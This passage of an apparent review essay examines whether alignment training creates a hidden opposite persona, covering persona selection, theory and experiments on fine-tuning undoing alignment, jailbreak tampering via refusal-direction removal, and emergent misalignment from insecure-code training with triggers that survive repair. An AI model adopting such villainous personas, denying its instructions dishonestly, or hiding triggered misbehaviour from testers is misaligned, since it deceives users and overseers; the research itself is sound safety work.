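One of their experiments directly tests whether fine-tuning selects a character learned in pretraining. For each of five articles of the constitution, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited it. The model that had read the comments throughout pretraining still cited the article, at 21 percent of its usual rate on average. The model that hadn't read them never did, since it couldn't have known the article existed. At least part of the assistant's behavior therefore came from the character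 learned in pretraining, not from the fine-tuning examples.

The gain on the dilemmas appeared when the fine-tuning replies were in the character's own voice, but mostly didn't show when they were the original replies from the source datasets. A mixture of characters would behave this way, because replies that don't sound like a character are weak evidence for it.

Minder and colleagues got the result closest to sharpening by tampering with the finished models. They either replaced the marker that opens the assistant's turn or removed a direction in the model's internal activations that controls refusals. Both changes destroyed much of the resistance to jailbreaks in every model, and the models with the built-in character lost the most. One explanation they offer is that better alignment gives a model a sharper internal representation of harmful behavior, which an attacker can exploit. That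 would resemble the rise in β that Wolf and colleagues suspected.

But a model that resists more attacks to begin with can lose more resistance without becoming easier to attack than other models. If tampering takes one model from resisting 90 percent of attacks to 20 percent, and another from 70 to 20, the first has lost more, but both are now equally easy to attack. Also, no prompt can remove an internal direction. And the models that had the character throughout pretraining still did better on the moral dilemmas after both kinds of tampering.

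### Assistants as selected personas

Minder and colleagues built on an account from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim the idea as their own and credit Andreas, among others.

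As in the mixture picture, training examples and prompts both count as evidence, but here they are evidence for or against hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. On this account, a prompt full of harmful answers works because it is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with every request.

The account thus implies persistence, for much the same reason as BEB does. It gives no general reason to expect sharpening, because training reduces the weight of hypotheses that fit the training examples poorly.

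Lu and colleagues found that their Assistant Axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. There is also evidence from behavior that developers are unlikely to have trained. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with text that mentioned a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories and essays about dangerous AI. This is a small case of persistence, but it isn't evidence that Claude had such a goal, because the researchers supplied the premise.

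An example in the forum copy of the post *the persona selection model* comes closer to Nardo's prediction than anything above. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer like the good Terminator of the second *Terminator* film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. Training on the good character made it possible to bring out its evil counterpart just by giving a date, which presumably would not have worked on the untrained model.

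This works because the two Terminators share a name and a face, so examples of one also point to the other. An ordinary helpful assistant has no famous evil version from an earlier year. A base model can probably also play the evil Terminator as soon as someone names the film, so the training added a new cue for behavior that was already easy to reach.

A commenter under the forum copy objected that most of the evidence would have been just as easy to explain if it had come out the other way, and that surprising predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence. The reply cited a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38. The persona account could hardly have explained the opposite result. The objection is stronger for hidden opposites, because the account doesn't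 specify how much weight they have and so fits both a chatbot that flips easily and one that never does.

Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only reweighting. Outside the chat format, trained models mostly continue text as a base model would. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when the text was a list of instructions for producing a biological weapon. In another test, the user's message said a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it avoids, then broke off before the result. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 continued with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and with the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Over 50 such texts, its base model typically gave the preferred outcome a chance near 50 percent. If training had changed only the odds between possible Assistants, Sonnet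 4.5's predictions should also have stayed near 50 percent, because the coin flip was in the user's message.

Some attacks don't fit the account well either. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, and such strings seem unlikely to be evidence about anyone's character. Marks and colleagues think these attacks exploit faults in how the model simulates the Assistant. If so, bad behavior can persist for reasons unrelated to characters. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, expresses confidence that the account explains an important part of assistants' behavior, but less confidence that it is complete.

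Marks and colleagues break most sharply with the 2023 argument in their advice to developers. They want *more* text about admirable AI systems in training, and cite Tice and colleagues in support. But they keep a weaker form of Nardo's worry about plots. They think it's possible, though they don't predict it, that a model is writing a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which the Assistant is sincerely helpful at first and becomes corrupt later.

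They also expect certain kinds of training to backfire. Suppose developers want a chatbot to keep its instructions secret and train it to say that it doesn't know them. The reply is false, so a dishonest character is more likely to give it than an honest one, and training on it favors the dishonest character. If each false denial were twice as likely from a dishonest character, ten independent examples would raise that character's odds about a thousandfold. Training the chatbot to say that it can't share the instructions avoids the problem. This version of the Waluigi effect is narrower because it occurs only when the trained replies suit the opposite character better than the intended one.

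## Why further fine-tuning may undo alignment faster than it was learned

The BEB theorem is about prompts and holds the model's parameters fixed. But anyone who has the parameters, or access to a company's fine-tuning service, can also train the model further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training disturbs alignment far more than it disturbs pretraining, because alignment uses far less data. Their theorem concerns a return toward the base model, whereas the Waluigi effect is a turn to the opposite of the trained behavior.

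### Training as data compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses about −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gives probability p, so more likely tokens take fewer bits. Training minimizes the loss, which is the average of −log p, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a trained model as a compressor of its training data. They measure how well it fits a dataset by the compression rate, which is the compressed length divided by the original length.

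The idealized model arranges the responses in a dataset as a tree that branches at every token, with a probability at each node. Because a finite model can't learn branches of unlimited depth, it keeps only the top layers and gives the responses in this shortened tree the shortest possible codes. Larger models keep more layers. When the model compresses several datasets together, each node's probability is an average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes, so a small dataset has little influence on the code.

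### What the theorem says

Call the pretraining data Dₚ, the alignment data Dₐ and the further fine-tuning data Dₜ. The theorem uses two ratios of their sizes:

k = |Dₚ| / |Dₐ|, much greater than 1

l = |Dₜ| / |Dₐ|, much less than 1

Let γₚ and γₐ be the compression rates on the pretraining and alignment data, each minus a constant, so that a lower value means a better fit. As l grows,

dγₐ/dl = Θ(−k × dγₚ/dl), with dγₚ/dl < 0 and dγₐ/dl > 0

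where Θ means that the two sides agree up to a constant factor. Further fine-tuning thus worsens the fit to the alignment data and improves the fit to the pretraining data, and the change for the alignment data is larger by a factor of about k.

This version comes from the team's project page at Peking University. It assumes that the pretraining data consist of three parts of equal size, with the alignment data distributed like one part and the further fine-tuning data like another. Within each part, response probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are much more common than the rest. The model learns from all the data together, in no particular order.

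In the 2024 preprint, both fits changed in the same direction. That would mean the model forgets the smaller dataset faster, but not that it returns to an earlier state. The revised theorem predicts a return because it assumes that the new data resemble part of the pretraining data. Alignment training makes one part of the pretraining text overrepresented, and the new data restore some of the balance.

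### The ratio in numbers

A simplified example shows where the factor k comes from. Suppose the training data consists of three kinds of document that don't overlap, and the model assigns each kind a probability equal to its share of the data.

| Kind of document | Pretraining | Alignment | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
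| Harmful answers | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |

Here k is 3,000. The single harmful answer raises the loss on the alignment data by about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ nats per document, because refusals now have a slightly smaller share. It lowers the average loss on the pretraining data by about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, a change 3,000 times smaller, as the theorem predicts.

But both changes are tiny, and so is the effect of the alignment data, which raised the share of refusals only from 33.33 to 33.36 percent. Real alignment training changes a model's behavior far more, because it comes last and a network's parameters respond strongly to recent examples. The theorem doesn't account for this order.

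The example also doesn't show that alignment is easier to undo than to learn. On average, each of the 1,000 refusals lowered the loss on the alignment data by about 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ nats, twice as much as the harmful answer raised it. Making refusals and harmful answers equally common again would take 1,000 harmful answers, as many documents as the alignment data contained. Ji and colleagues call a model elastic if a much smaller dataset than the alignment data can bring it back close to its starting point. Their theorem compares how much the same training raises the loss on two datasets, so its factor of k doesn't measure how much data it takes to bring the model back.

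Further fine-tuning on harmful answers can carry the model past the base model's behavior. In the example, the fit to the pretraining data is best after 500 harmful answers, and then worsens as harmful answers become overrepresented. The theorem covers only the beginning of this process, where l is small.

### Is it easier to go back than forward?

The experiments don't depend on the theorem, and some of them test the comparison it leaves out. To test what they call resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, TruthfulQA and the safety dataset BeaverTails. They divided each dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. They then trained earlier copies on replies generated by later ones, and vice versa.

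Training a later copy on an earlier one's replies gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely. For Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, one pair of losses was 0.1719 and 0.1721, while for Llama 3 8B on Alpaca the largest gap was between 0.2268 and 0.3229.

Resistance isn't the only possible explanation for such a consistent result. A model's loss on another model's text is the entropy of that text (how unpredictable it is even to the model that wrote it) plus the KL divergence between the two models. If later copies write less predictable replies, training on those replies gives a higher loss even when the KL divergence is the same in both directions. Subtracting the entropy would remove this problem. The comparisons also start from a model already trained on a third of the fine-tuning data, so none of them measures the distance back to the base model.

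### Models that fall further after more alignment

Ji and colleagues report the result closest to the sharpening claim, which they call rebound. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 good examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. In one task, the good examples were positive film reviews from IMDb and the bad ones were negative reviews. In the other, they were safe and unsafe replies from BeaverTails. They used separate models to measure the share of positive reviews in the first task and the average safety of the replies in the second.

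Models trained on more good examples performed better at first, but they got worse faster once training on bad examples began, and they ended up worse than models trained on fewer good examples. The decline then slowed and leveled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast drop to the model being far from its pretraining distribution, and the leveling off to it having nearly returned.

A fast drop in alignment would not be surprising by itself, since a more aligned model has more alignment to lose. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends the theory to single training examples, adds that examples far from an aligned model's predictions undo its alignment the most. A well-aligned model gives harmful replies very low probability, so fine-tuning on them should change it quickly at first.

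The change of order implies that the additional good examples changed something in the model besides its score. If one parameter determined the score, and two copies of the network were trained in small steps on the same bad examples, the copy that started higher couldn't end up lower. Their scores would first have to become equal, and from then on the copies would be identical.

It is less clear what they changed. A model trained on 10,000 positive film reviews has also learned what film reviews look like in that dataset, which could help it learn to write negative ones. Training on neutral reviews in the same format would be a useful control. The theorem also doesn't predict the result. Ji and colleagues compare datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one, so further fine-tuning should undo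 less of the alignment learned from a larger dataset.

Rebound also grew with model size and pretraining data. Ji and colleagues found that the scores of larger Qwen models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, dropped faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama checkpoints showed the same pattern as pretraining increased from 2 to 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. More pretraining data means a larger k, so the theory at least predicts the direction of this effect correctly.

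But heavily pretrained models may just be more sensitive to any change. Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that after instruction tuning, an OLMo-1B model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to modification in general. Such a model could lose its alignment quickly without being drawn toward its pretraining distribution.

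Ji and colleagues also reversed the order on film reviews, training the Qwen models on negative reviews first and positive ones afterward. The effect appeared again and was again stronger in larger models. Rebound therefore works in both directions, like Nardo's argument about signs. All the models in the main experiment were trained on at least 1,000 good examples, so the experiment compares more alignment with less. To test whether alignment makes bad behavior easier to train in than it was before, researchers would also have to train the base model on the bad examples.

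### Going back is different from turning around

Suppose a base model gives hostile answers to 5 percent of ordinary questions, and alignment training cuts this to 0.1 percent. If further fine-tuning on something unrelated brings the rate back to 5 percent, the model has lost its alignment, a change called reversion. If the rate rises to 40 percent, the model has become much worse than it was before alignment training. This is inversion, and a return to pretraining behavior can't explain it.

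Rebound experiments can't distinguish the two, because the bad examples directly teach the opposite of what the good ones taught. A model trained on negative reviews may end up writing almost nothing else, making it more negative than a base model that writes both kinds. Ji and colleagues interpret the leveling off as a return to pretraining, but it could also occur because the model already writes few positive reviews. A better test would be to train a model on something narrow and then look for changes in its other behavior.

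### Bad code and bad answers to everything else

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models for their paper *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) on a dataset in which the assistant writes code with security vulnerabilities. The models then also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

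The effect did not appear in two essential controls: fine-tuning on secure code, and fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The first shows that the effect isn't a side effect of training on code. For the second, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the tokens are nearly identical to those in the original insecure-code data and only the implied intent differs. The behavior that spreads to other questions apparently comes from what the code implies about an assistant that would slip it to an unsuspecting user, rather than from the bad code itself.

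Other groups have repeated the experiment and found that narrow bad training can have broad effects, but doesn't always. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code increased misalignment on all six benchmarks, including by 23.1 percentage points for deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 13.4 on the paper's own alignment benchmark. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared fine-tuning on secure and insecure code in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, using 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. Alignment scores fell after insecure code in all four models. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B.

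### An inverted assistant or a villain from pretraining?

On Nardo's account, the bad character in these experiments would be the assistant with its values reversed, and alignment training would have helped specify it. Alternatively, the model may have learned villainous characters from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning on insecure code may have selected one of them, as the persona selection account would suggest.

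There is good evidence that models learn villainous characters during pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a sparse autoencoder to break down a model's internal activity into many separate features. The feature that most effectively steered the original model toward misalignment was one the paper calls the "toxic persona". In the pretraining data, this feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it is most active on those that try to change the assistant's character.

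*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of internal directions that four unrelated domains of bad training had in common and that the model already had before that training. It then tested more directly whether these directions cause misalignment. Removing them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to 0.0 percent. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4 percent. Removing them from the parameter updates instead had almost no effect, leaving the rate at 26.6 percent.

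That is strong evidence that the directions carry the bad behavior, but "before fine-tuning" here means before the bad fine-tuning. A villain inside a model that has already been through alignment training could in principle be a product of that training, so answering the question requires evidence from models that have only been pretrained.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how aligned its answers would be after that fine-tuning. This worked with both the pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, so some of what leads to misaligned answers is detectable before alignment training begins. However, the activity also reflects what a question is about, and some topics may offer more opportunity for a bad answer.

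Tice and colleagues took models pretrained on different texts about AI and fine-tuned them on the same three bad datasets, one of them about extreme sports. All four of their main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on any one of the datasets. No pretraining condition was consistently better, and the answers were comparably extreme in all of them.

This counts against several explanations. If a detailed good character supplied most of the material for its opposite, the model pretrained on extra stories about good AI should have turned out worst, but it didn't. The model pretrained without most writing about AI also failed to resist, which is evidence against bad AI characters in the text being the source. It may have drawn on human villains instead, since the filter left in ordinary crime and cruelty. The results are also hard to explain as simple reversion to the base models,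 because those differed widely in how often they chose misaligned actions.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They traced such features to human-written text, including stories about villains. Fine-tuning on those texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instruction–response pairs made from the same content did.

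This makes sense in the mixture picture. A novel with a villain is evidence about its author and characters but little evidence about who answers questions in a chat, while a villainous reply in the assistant's place is direct evidence about the assistant. So the villain can come from pretraining even though training on more stories about villains isn't what brings it out.

### Erosion, collapse and dishonesty

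*Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the effect as an erosion of earlier alignment, which is close to reversion, rather than as fine-tuning selecting a villain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* supports a similar view by citing a finding that the internal activity of misaligned models moves toward that of the base model along a shared alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 would mean the same direction).

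*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code. The correlation was −0.60, and it remained after controlling for model size. A correlation this strong can arise even if well-aligned models are not especially fragile. If initial and final scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between the initial score and the change would be −0.71. The final scores would be a better test of sharpening, which requires the better-aligned models to end up below the others. The paper also cautions that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

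Erosion can explain why safety behavior weakens, but it explains the controls less well. Training on secure code or on code for a security course also changes the parameters, yet it leaves alignment mostly intact. An erosion account would need to explain why only training that implies bad intent weakens alignment.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* suggests that the model shifts toward dark archetypes while its ability to represent personas breaks down. Some of the bad answers would then come from a damaged character rather than a well-defined evil one. That would be neither reversion nor inversion, since a model can lose a consistent character without acquiring the opposite values.

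Another candidate is dishonesty. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment, and builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning on math problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined to evil. If the model can tell that a proof is wrong, an author who presents it as correct is more likely to be careless or dishonest, even though a wrong proof is neither villainous nor the reverse of a typical assistant's values. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot trained to deny that it has instructions.

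### Training the good behavior back in

If later training easily undoes earlier training, good examples should also undo emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. Misalignment on the standard questions fell substantially, but the models still occasionally gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding data. The paper found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1.

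The repaired models behave much like the hidden opposite that Nardo imagined, with bad behavior that appears when a prompt contains a trigger missing from ordinary questions. But here the bad behavior came from a known dataset, and researchers knew which prompts to try. A developer who tested such a model only on the standard questions would have concluded that the repair had worked.
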